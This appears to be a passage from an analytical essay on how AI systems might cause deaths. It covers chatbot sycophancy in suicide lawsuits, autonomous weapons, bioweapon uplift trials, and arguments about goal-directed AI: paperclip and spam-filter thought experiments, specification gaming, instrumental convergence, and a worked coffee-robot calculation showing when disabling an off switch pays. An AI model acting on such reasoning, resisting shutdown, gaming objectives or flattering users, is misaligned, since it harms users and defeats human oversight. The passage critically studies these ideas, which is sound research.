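A death that follows a conversation with a chatbot is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. If ChatGPT's users had the same risk as everyone else, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some would have discussed it with the chatbot first. Conversations with ChatGPT may also have prevented other suicides, but those cases wouldn't lead to lawsuits. So we can't tell from the lawsuits whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

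The content of the conversations is better evidence, and research suggests why chatbots might respond as the families describe. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This makes chatbots prone to agreeing too readily, which is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Wan used, because it had made the model too flattering. Business Standard (2026) describes two studies of related behaviour. In one, published in Science, 11 AI models endorsed users' positions 49 per cent more often than people did. In the other, published in Nature, models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and endorsed more false beliefs. The newspaper points out that neither study shows that sycophancy caused Wan's death.

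John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology, doubts that the lawsuits will transform the AI industry as litigation transformed the tobacco industry. He says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* that it is "not that easy" to prove how a technology harmed a particular person. Much of the case against smoking came from comparing death rates in large groups of smokers and non-smokers, and the lawsuits provide no comparable evidence about chatbots.

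### Weapons that select their own targets

Armies use software to kill on purpose, and some of that software selects the targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on and may limit it to an area and a period of time. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a general description such as the signal of an enemy radar or the shape of a tank. If the match is close enough, the weapon attacks. The person who switched it on does not know beforehand exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

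Such weapons are older than modern AI. A landmine is a crude example, with weight as its target profile. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). The battery's computer showed an incoming missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without an order to fire. This is one of the better-documented cases of a weapon's software killing someone nobody had decided to attack, although the software did not use machine learning.

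The best-known claim about a newer weapon concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that forces allied with Libya's government had used it against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. There is good evidence that the drone was in Libya, but not that it ever chose a target there, because the panel did not describe a particular attack in which it did so or say that such an attack had killed anybody. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to.

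In Ukraine, many drones use AI only for the last part of the flight. A pilot picks the target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. The developers of one Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, told New Scientist in 2023 that it had also found and attacked targets without a pilot, on a small scale, but the only evidence for this is their statement.

Human approval can also be little more than a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers and reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the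 whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, because people approved the strikes. It would have led to deaths because officers trusted it, much as a chatbot's medical advice might if a patient trusted it, but the people who died were not the ones who used the program.

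### Misuse and the biology trial

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A victim's family alleges that ChatGPT guided the accused man in planning the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that would have prevented it. OpenAI could also invoke the legal rule that someone else's later, deliberate crime can break the chain of liability. Any help from ChatGPT may well have made little difference, since people have carried out similar shootings without chatbots for decades.

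Uplift could matter far more for biological weapons, because the necessary skills are rare and the number of possible victims is large. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this uplift in 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants attempted a series of tasks that stood in for the practical skills needed to make such weapons. One group could use the AI models of mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

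With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would have nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot couldn't turn an average novice into a competent virologist, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

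AI developers have sounded more worried. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with an agent based on ChatGPT. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

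That statement is compatible with the trial because the two are about different people. The novices had trouble with practical work, and written advice does little for someone who has never handled the equipment. A well-resourced group can hire people who have. It may instead lack expertise in a neighbouring field or an explanation of why an experiment failed, and a model can supply both in text. Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4 fit this explanation, since the model evidently helped much more with written plans than AI helped the novices in the lab. People who used the model to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

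The models were also about a year apart, and nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with the models of 2026, so the reassuring result may be out of date even for novices. However, Anthropic's statement is a developer's judgement about its own product, and it describes the model without the safeguards that users normally face. In practice, a hostile group's uplift would depend on whether it could get around those safeguards, steal the model or find an equally capable one without safeguards.

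### Harm that nobody chose

None of this requires a machine to have goals. Someone who thinks a language model only predicts text can still accept that one gave Wan a dangerous schedule or that one might help a terrorist. The position is strong because most of its claims can be checked against chat logs, military records and experiments without settling what goes on inside a model.

It explains the program's part in a death less well. No engineer at Google wrote a mission to Miami airport, and nothing in the complaint suggests that Gavalas asked for one. His trust in Gemini explains why he drove there, but not why the model produced the instructions. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* reports that the family's lawyers call the model's behaviour an expected result of Google's design choices, which puts the responsibility back on people.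 That may be legally right, but the designers did not choose this outcome either, and knowing that they were careless would not have let anyone predict what the model would do.

A theory about human malice and misplaced trust explains less about agents than about chatbots. A chatbot's bad advice harms nobody until a person acts on it, but an agent with a login to a hospital's computers can act without convincing anyone. It could delete patients' records while doing a harmless job for an employee who meant no harm and had received no bad advice. To judge how likely that is, we would need to know what leads an AI system to take one action rather than another, which the theory does not explain.

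## Thought experiments about machines that follow goals

Some people think a capable AI system would take whichever action best served its goal, and that this action could kill people even if the goal was harmless, the program worked perfectly, and no user was malicious or gullible. No existing system has had the power they have in mind, so they usually explain the danger with thought experiments.

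Dennett, the philosopher who used a chess computer to explain goals, called stories of this kind intuition pumps. Goldberg, in *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett*, quotes his definition of them as "little stories designed to provoke a heartfelt, table-thumping intuition" about whatever claim the storyteller is defending. In Brockman's *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (1996), Dennett recalls that he first used the term to criticize John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. "They're not arguments, they're stories," Dennett says, although he likes such stories and writes them himself.

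A thought experiment can refute a general claim. For example, one coherent description of a machine that kills without hatred disproves the claim that a machine would have to hate people before it killed them. But a thought experiment can't establish how likely such a machine is, or whether the systems that companies build resemble it. Adding more thought experiments doesn't help if they all depend on the same unproven assumption.

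In the filmed lesson *Daniel Dennett: An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett suggests that listeners "turn the knobs" of a thought experiment, a test he learned from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. They change one detail at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. Some thought experiments turn out to work only because the listener was not thinking clearly about part of the problem.

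### The machine does what was said, not what was meant

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Roman poem from about AD 8, the god Bacchus offers King Midas a wish, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His bread hardens, his wine becomes liquid gold, and he begs the god to take the gift back. The daughter who turns to gold in some versions is a later addition, best known from Nathaniel Hawthorne. In Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, from 1797, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and then forgets the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves keep fetching water.

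The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and applied such tales to computers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells the apprentice's story and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a magic paw for £200. An official soon tells him that machinery has killed his son and that the factory is paying £200 in consolation. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His 1964 book, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), describes "an inexorable machine of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

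The wishes go wrong in different ways. Midas asked for an outcome he turned out not to want. The apprentice did want water, but he had no way to stop it coming. The man with the paw wanted exactly £200 and could not have foreseen how it would come. Wiener's own examples repeat the apprentice's problem and Midas's. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

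The monkey's paw is the weakest comparison. A machine that only took its instructions literally would look for an easy way to get £200, and causing a fatal factory accident is not easy. In Jacobs's story, a holy man enchanted the paw to teach people that interfering with fate is dangerous. The paw therefore has something close to malice, which the argument about AI is not supposed to require.

Wiener's argument also depends on the machine acting so fast, and so irrevocably, that nobody has the information to intervene before it finishes. People often leave out this condition when they quote him. A badly stated purpose becomes a disaster only if nobody can correct it. If the factory's owner counts his stock every Friday, he loses a week's bottles and changes the program. The old stories also end with a rescue, since Bacchus lets Midas wash the gift off in a river and the sorcerer comes home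 in time.

The best-known objection is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, responds to a version of this objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thinks a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for the people who set that goal. Russell replies that the machine may well be aware of the problems, but that they are "none of its concern" if avoiding them is not part of its goal.

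Russell is right that understanding a wish is different from acting on it. A swindler may understand what his victim wants better than the victim's friends do, and use that knowledge to rob the victim. So Brooks's objection fails if he means that understanding alone makes a system safe.

A weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss. If a system can work out what people mean, its makers can try to make "do what we mean" its goal. Bostrom, whose paperclip story comes next, suggested this in 2003, when he wrote that a very intelligent system could help determine the real intention behind a request. Neither Midas nor the apprentice had that option. Today's language models also learn a lot about people's unspoken wishes from text, and a model asked to reduce spam normally interprets the request as ruling out killing people. The dispute then moves from whether a machine could understand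 us to whether training can reliably make it act on what it understands.

### A harmless goal can have lethal means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the most famous of these thought experiments in two passages of a 2003 conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first describes a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". It would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he supposes that well-meaning programmers build such a system by mistake, and that it turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

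Bostrom meant the paperclip maximizer as an illustration, not a prediction. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the example works because nobody is likely to build such a system and because paperclips carry little emotional weight. A machine told to win a war would seem dangerous from the start, and the listener might blame the war for any harm, whereas harm done by a paperclip machine can only be blamed on its pursuit of the goal.

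Armstrong (2014), in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, tells a similar story about a spam filter that becomes intelligent and powerful. To reduce the spam people receive, it could have all the spammers killed, shut down the internet, or have everyone killed. In Armstrong's other example, a system has the goal of raising happiness as measured by surveys, so it publicly executes anyone who reports being unhappy. Philosophers call such a result a perverse instantiation, because it satisfies the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, writes that most of the final goals we could give an AI allow perverse instantiations.

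Armstrong explains that people who say "filter out the spam" normally also mean "and don't kill everyone in the world". His hypothetical spam filter might understand this and still have no reason to comply, because "Its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been." Russell made the same argument five years later in his reply to Brooks.

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom later named it, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is the usual reply to the many listeners who object that anything so intelligent would see how pointless paperclips are. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing trips to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver. Even some sceptics of the danger accept this much, including the economist Bryan Caplan, who agreed with the claim that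 AIs are "not automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

The reply shows that intelligence does not guarantee a sensible goal. The story also depends on developers producing a system with one absurd goal and nothing else, and the reply does not show that they would. Bostrom's superintelligence has a single explicit goal at the top of its design, and he recommended that kind of design because such a system could also keep a friendly goal. Training instead determines what today's language models steer towards, which may be a jumble of habits rather than one overriding goal.

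A system asked for a thousand paperclips, instead of as many as possible, could make a thousand and stop. Bostrom considered a similar change in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and argued that a system trying to make its success as certain as possible might still go on using resources to check its count, because it could never be completely sure. A system that stops when it is 99 per cent sure has no such reason to continue. The disaster therefore depends on an unlimited demand in the goal, which may be explicit, as in "as many as possible", or hidden, as in the demand for maximum certainty.

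The lethal outcome in these thought experiments depends just as much on the machine's power. An ordinary spam filter can only move messages between folders, so it cannot kill spammers. Even if it could, killing would be a poor way to reduce spam if the police switched the filter off after the first death. Killing becomes the best plan only for a system that predicts that nobody will stop it. Bostrom openly assumes such a system. He thinks it plausible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could defeat any attempt to stop it. Armstrong likewise gives his filter "great power" before it kills anybody.

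### Indifference is enough

Both of those machines kill people without disliking them. The physicist Stephen Hawking made this point when he answered questions from the public in 2015. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, in an answer reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably does not hate ants, but if the area to be flooded has an anthill in it, that is "too bad for the ants". Hawking repeated the comparison in his last book, according to *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (World Economic Forum, 2018).

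Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, put the same idea more starkly. In a chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People often quote the sentence alone, but in the chapter it comes after an AI has gained control in a scenario that Yudkowsky presented as imagined. The AI learns to design proteins, has laboratories make them, and within about a week controls machines that can rearrange matter on a large scale. Yudkowsky left open that a smarter mind might find a better way.

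The remark that a machine could use our atoms for something else is not very convincing if taken literally. All eight billion people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, so a system that needed raw material would have little reason to begin with us. The analogy of an engineer who floods a valley and drowns the ants there is a better guide, because he wants the valley and has no use for the ants. People need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and a system that used up or altered these on a large enough scale would kill us even if it had no use for our atoms.

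A biologist asked Hawking why an AI would want to take over anything. Living things compete for resources because billions of years of natural selection have favoured those that reproduce, the biologist said, but an AI has no such history. Hawking agreed that a designed system could in principle have any goals at all. But he replied, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a very intelligent system would probably try to survive and gather resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. A robot that fetches coffee, for example, would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. Hawking's reply is a substantial claim about how goals work, and the anthill example does not support it.

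The ants in the anthill analogy also differ from people in that they did not build the engineer, cannot bargain with him and have no legal protection. The law does sometimes protect small animals. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year and the dam flooded the valley, but biologists had already moved some of the fish to another river. The species could not protect itself, and it survived because some people cared enough to help it.

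This suggests that how indifferent a system is matters. If a powerful system could spare humanity by giving up very little, even a slight concern for people might be enough to make it do so, whereas a system with no concern would not give up even that. The machine in the story has no concern for people because it is described as having paperclips as its only goal. It is an open question whether the same would be true of a system that learned from human writing and that developers trained to be helpful.

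### The more capable side decides

Russell's "gorilla problem", from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is an argument against relying on humans to win if a powerful system's goals conflicted with ours. You On AI's *Stuart Russell* explains that the ancestors of gorillas and humans separated about ten million years ago, that humans became more intelligent, and that the future of gorillas now depends on what humans choose to do. Russell asks whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines of substantially greater intelligence, wording that The Next Web also reports. Armstrong had earlier made the same argument with chimpanzees, which number a few hundred thousand while humans number several billion, although our brains are not much bigger than theirs.

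Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. He calls this "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because we let them. Russell's answer is a good one, because a machine would not need to beat people at everything to end up in control, just as people took control of chimpanzees' forests without beating them at everything.

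Intelligence alone may not have put us in that position. An unarmed person who meets a gorilla in a forest gets little help from having a larger brain. People overcame other animals with language, tools and work accumulated over tens of thousands of years, and Armstrong also includes our ability to cooperate in groups of millions. A single AI system would begin without any of this. He suggests that it could catch up by copying itself, running the copies at high speed and linking them into a "super committee". This society of copies would then grow much faster than ours did. The history of gorillas cannot confirm this forecast about machines.

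Developers also choose how to train an AI system and test it before they release it, whereas gorillas had no influence over what people would want. This is probably the most hopeful difference between the two cases, but it helps only to the extent that developers can tell what goals their training has produced. The comparison with gorillas provides no evidence about whether they can.

People who accept the comparison often ask how exactly the machine would win, and the usual answer comes from chess. An amateur playing the best chess program can be almost certain that he will lose, although he cannot say which move will beat him. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains that if a programmer could predict each of his chess program's moves, he could play them himself, and the program would be no better than he was. To get a really good answer, Yudkowsky writes, "you must sacrifice your ability to predict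 the answer". Russell says of such a machine that we can no more "just switch it off" than we can beat AlphaGo, the champion program at the board game Go, by simply putting our stones in the right places.

Critics object that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules and lets both players see the whole board. Hidden information is the less serious difference. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. Wiener also noted in 1960 that nobody has a complete theory of chess, war or business. He pointed out that Admiral Nelson won battles by judging how inexperienced his opponents were, much as a chess player studies an opponent's old games. A more capable side can therefore have an advantage without knowing everything.

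A more important difference is that chess has fixed rules. A player knows every move open to his opponent, but in the real world a very capable system might find moves that nobody had thought possible. This makes the comparison with chess look too optimistic. However, experiments take time, machines break and plans fail through bad luck, problems that don't arise in chess. The two sides in chess also start equal, whereas people would control the power stations, factories and armies at the start of any conflict with AI. A grandmaster given an extra queen should beat a program that would otherwise beat him every time.

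The amateur's confidence that he will lose also has a foundation that the comparison cannot supply. Chess players have ratings, which they earn from their results. Under the usual system, called Elo, a player whose rating is d points below his opponent's should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A gap of 800 points gives 1/101, or about one point in every hundred games. The forecast is reliable because people have checked the formula against an enormous number of games. Nobody has a rating for humanity or for an AI system in a struggle over the physical world, and there is no record of such games from which to work one out. Someone who has other grounds to think that the gap would be enormous can fairly use chess to explain why he can't name the winning move. He can't use it to show that there would be a gap.

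Each story therefore leaves something for evidence or argument to supply:

| Story | Claim it illustrates | What must still be argued |
|---|---|---|
| Midas, the apprentice and the monkey's paw | A system can do what someone said and not what he meant | Training leaves such gaps in real systems, and nobody corrects them in time |
| Paperclip maximizer | A harmless goal can lead to lethal actions | Real systems will have goals without limits and the power to pursue them |
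| Spam filter | Understanding an unspoken limit is not a reason to obey it | Developers cannot reliably train systems to obey such limits |
| Ants and the dam | Killing people does not require hatred | A system would need what people live on, and would care too little to spare them |
| Atoms | People's survival could have a cost for a system | A system could gain control of matter on that scale |
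| Gorillas | The more capable side decides what happens to the other | AI would gain a comparable advantage even though people design it |
| Chess | We can expect to lose without knowing how | The gap in ability would be large enough to outweigh luck and our head start |

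## Why a system with goals might take harmful actions

The argument behind these stories has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build capable agents.
2. The agents' goals may differ from the ones their makers intended.
3. Resources, access to other systems and staying switched on are useful for many different goals.
4. People can stand in the way of all three.
5. So a capable enough agent may harm people.

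Most of the argument comes from three works. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. It called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) added the orthogonality thesis, which supports the second premise, and named the third instrumental convergence. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) extended the argument to a permanent loss of human control and assigned a probability to each step.

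Carlsmith's version of the argument has six premises, and he estimated the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones were true. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful agents (65 per cent). There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent). Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 per cent). Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways (65 per cent). Their power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole permanently loses power (40 per cent). That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

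Step 5 above is a much weaker claim. It would be true if a single agent killed a single patient, so someone can accept it and still think Carlsmith's estimate is far too high.

The first premise is a forecast about what companies will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the usual reason to believe it: a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace paid labour, so it is worth a great deal of money. Some critics doubt that anyone could build a system powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. This counts against Carlsmith's conclusion, but an agent needs far less power to harm somebody.

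### How an agent could get the wrong goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can go with almost any goal. A chess program shows why this is plausible. The program searches for the moves that lead to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search looks for the quickest way to lose, just as capably. But the thesis only concerns what is possible. Hardly anyone builds chess programs to lose, so to show that a wrong goal is likely, we need to explain how one could arise by accident.

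A system with goals might take harmful actions through specification gaming, which means meeting a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper critical of the whole argument, describes an agent in a simulated garden that was rewarded in training for seeing fewer dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

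A system can also learn the wrong goal in training even when the reward is right. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that learned to play a game in which it collected keys and was rewarded for using them to open chests. Since every chest needed a key, an agent that pursued keys for their own sake did just as well in training as one that pursued chests. When researchers moved the agent to a version of the game with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

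This second kind of error is harder to find beforehand. A developer who watches the gardening agent can see the bucket and correct the reward. Nothing the key collector did in training would have looked wrong, because the two goals lead to different actions only in a situation that training did not include.

Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts they would be large enough to support Carlsmith's conclusion. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To endanger humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything people would lose.

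Russell tells a story in which a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can try out drugs. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it had this goal, and then asked whether it would consider infecting everybody. Its reply was that it would not, because the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives. Thorstad argues that systems trained on so much human writing are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a simple game-playing program.

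The exchange is better evidence of what a language model understands than of what it would do as an agent, because the right answer to Thorstad's question was obvious and giving it required no trade-off. GPT-4o is also the model that Bowen Wan used, and if her parents are right, it gave the correct limit and later broke it. Thorstad is right, though, that many of the textbook examples come from very simple systems. Researchers can learn how often agents built on language models go wrong in the same way only by observing them.

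### The coffee robot

Bostrom lists five things that are useful for most goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Russell illustrates the first with a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch coffee.

Suppose the robot's only goal is for the coffee to arrive. If nobody interferes, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will try to switch it off on the way, so if it leaves its off switch working, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. If it disables the switch before setting out, the delay lowers its chance of success from 95 to 93 per cent, but this is still higher than 85.5 per cent, so disabling the switch is the better plan for achieving its goal.

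In general, if *p* is the chance of success without interference, *q* the chance of a switch-off and *c* the cost of preventing it, prevention pays whenever *c* is less than *p* × *q*. Here that threshold is 9.5 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Success if it allows a switch-off | Success if it tries to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a switch-off | 85.5% | 93% |
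| 1% chance of a switch-off | 94.05% | 93% |
| 10% chance of a switch-off, but people notice one attempt in five and switch it off | 85.5% | 74.4% |

The robot can do all this without fearing death. If switching itself off would somehow deliver the coffee, that would be its best plan. But it does need some representation of itself and its switch. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists situational awareness as a precondition of the argument. A system has situational awareness if it has information about what it is and whether it is still in training.

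The robots in the first and last rows have the same goal and differ only in how good they are at disabling a switch unnoticed. So if a clumsy robot always lets people switch it off, that is little evidence that a more skilful one would too. An engineer who saw years of good behaviour from the clumsy robot could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had the right goal.

A penalty for disabling the switch could remove the robot's reason to do it, but the penalty would have to cover every way of avoiding a switch-off. If the robot's goal counted disabling the switch as a loss equal to a tenth of a cup of coffee, prevention would score 0.93 − 0.1 = 0.83, which is worse than 0.855. But a robot that loses points only for touching the switch could still lock people out of the kitchen, which is another case of specification gaming.

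The same kind of calculation often counts against the other items on Bostrom's list. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. Staying switched on until the job is done helps with nearly every job, but acquiring a great deal of money or equipment helps mainly with goals that are very large, very hard or never finished.

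Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to do what the goal requires. They may be right about rationality, but a robot that ranks plans by how much coffee they will produce would still give a low rank to any plan in which an engineer reprograms it to make tea, because it ranks them while it still has the old goal.

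### Counting the goals a system might have

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, examines what we can predict about an agent when, unlike with the coffee robot, we don't know its goal.

Suppose a system can be off or on. Being off leads to one end state, while being on lets the system choose among three others. If we draw the value it places on each state independently from the same distribution, with a negligible chance of ties, each state is equally likely to have the highest value. Three of the four require staying on, so staying on is the best choice three times in four. If being on led to 99 states instead, it would be the best choice 99 times in 100.

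Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that does not require the values to be independent and applies to any set of values. For example, the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 3 falls on "off" in six of them and on one of the other states in 18. Their theorem covers agents that move through many states over time and care less about later rewards than earlier ones. Roughly, if the options that one action leads to include a relabelled copy of all the options that a second action leads to, then at least as many ways of assigning the values favour the first action as the second.

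The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the value of the best future an agent could reach from it, averaged over the goals the agent might have. If values in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "on" has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws, and "off" has a power of 0.5. Even within the model, more power is not always better. An appendix gives a case in which the action that leads to more power is a detour that most goals do not favour.

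The original theorem was about perfectly optimal agents, which nobody can build. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends it to a wide range of decision procedures that someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting. For trained systems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts a tendency to seek power only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The key collector shows that learned policies don't always optimize that function.

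### What the counting leaves out

One of Thorstad's objections uses an example he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the small case has ten of these states behind "off" and still three behind "on", the chance of "off" becomes ten in 13, or 77 per cent. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would then go to Dreamland. Either we can make AI safe by adding harmless states like these, or a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same. If it would, the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do, and the fact that "off" was a single state was not enough reason to expect most agents to avoid it.

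I take the objection to defeat the bare count.

 

Tarsney's argument avoids this objection because it compares what an agent can do in each position without counting states. By doing nothing, an agent that stays on could usually get the same outcome as if it had been switched off, and it could also get other outcomes by acting. He proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is therefore more likely than not to choose to stay on. He acknowledges that this involves some idealization, such as assuming that the agent doesn't care whether it is off or merely idle.

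Gallow also assigns goals at random, and the same arithmetic applies in a game he describes called "Take or Wait?". An agent sees one prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With four prizes, the first is the best only one time in four, so the agent will probably wait. Gallow concludes that such agents are biased towards choices that leave more choices for later. He also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that leave less to chance.

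Gallow denies that any of these amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of destruction and the same choice again if it survives. Roulette offers more later choices, so a random goal is more likely to favour it than the safe option. The example is contrived, since an agent normally has to survive to have any choices, but it shows that the prediction depends on the situation. Gallow also warns that "more likely" need not mean "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He calls the thesis of instrumental convergence "mostly false", though he accepts that it contains some truth.

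Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. His example has three possible outcomes and two positions, neither of which is simply more powerful than the other. Position A lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Position B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the other two does better in A, where it scores 1, than in B, where it scores 4/5. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better in B, where it scores 3/5, than in A, where it scores 1/2.

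This difficulty disappears for an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position would serve its goal better, whatever that goal is. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-total control, and much less useful in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to that control and seeking power is risky and uses up resources. If he is right, the argument is of little use for predicting what today's agents will do, but it becomes more relevant as agents become more capable.

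### If training does not draw goals at random

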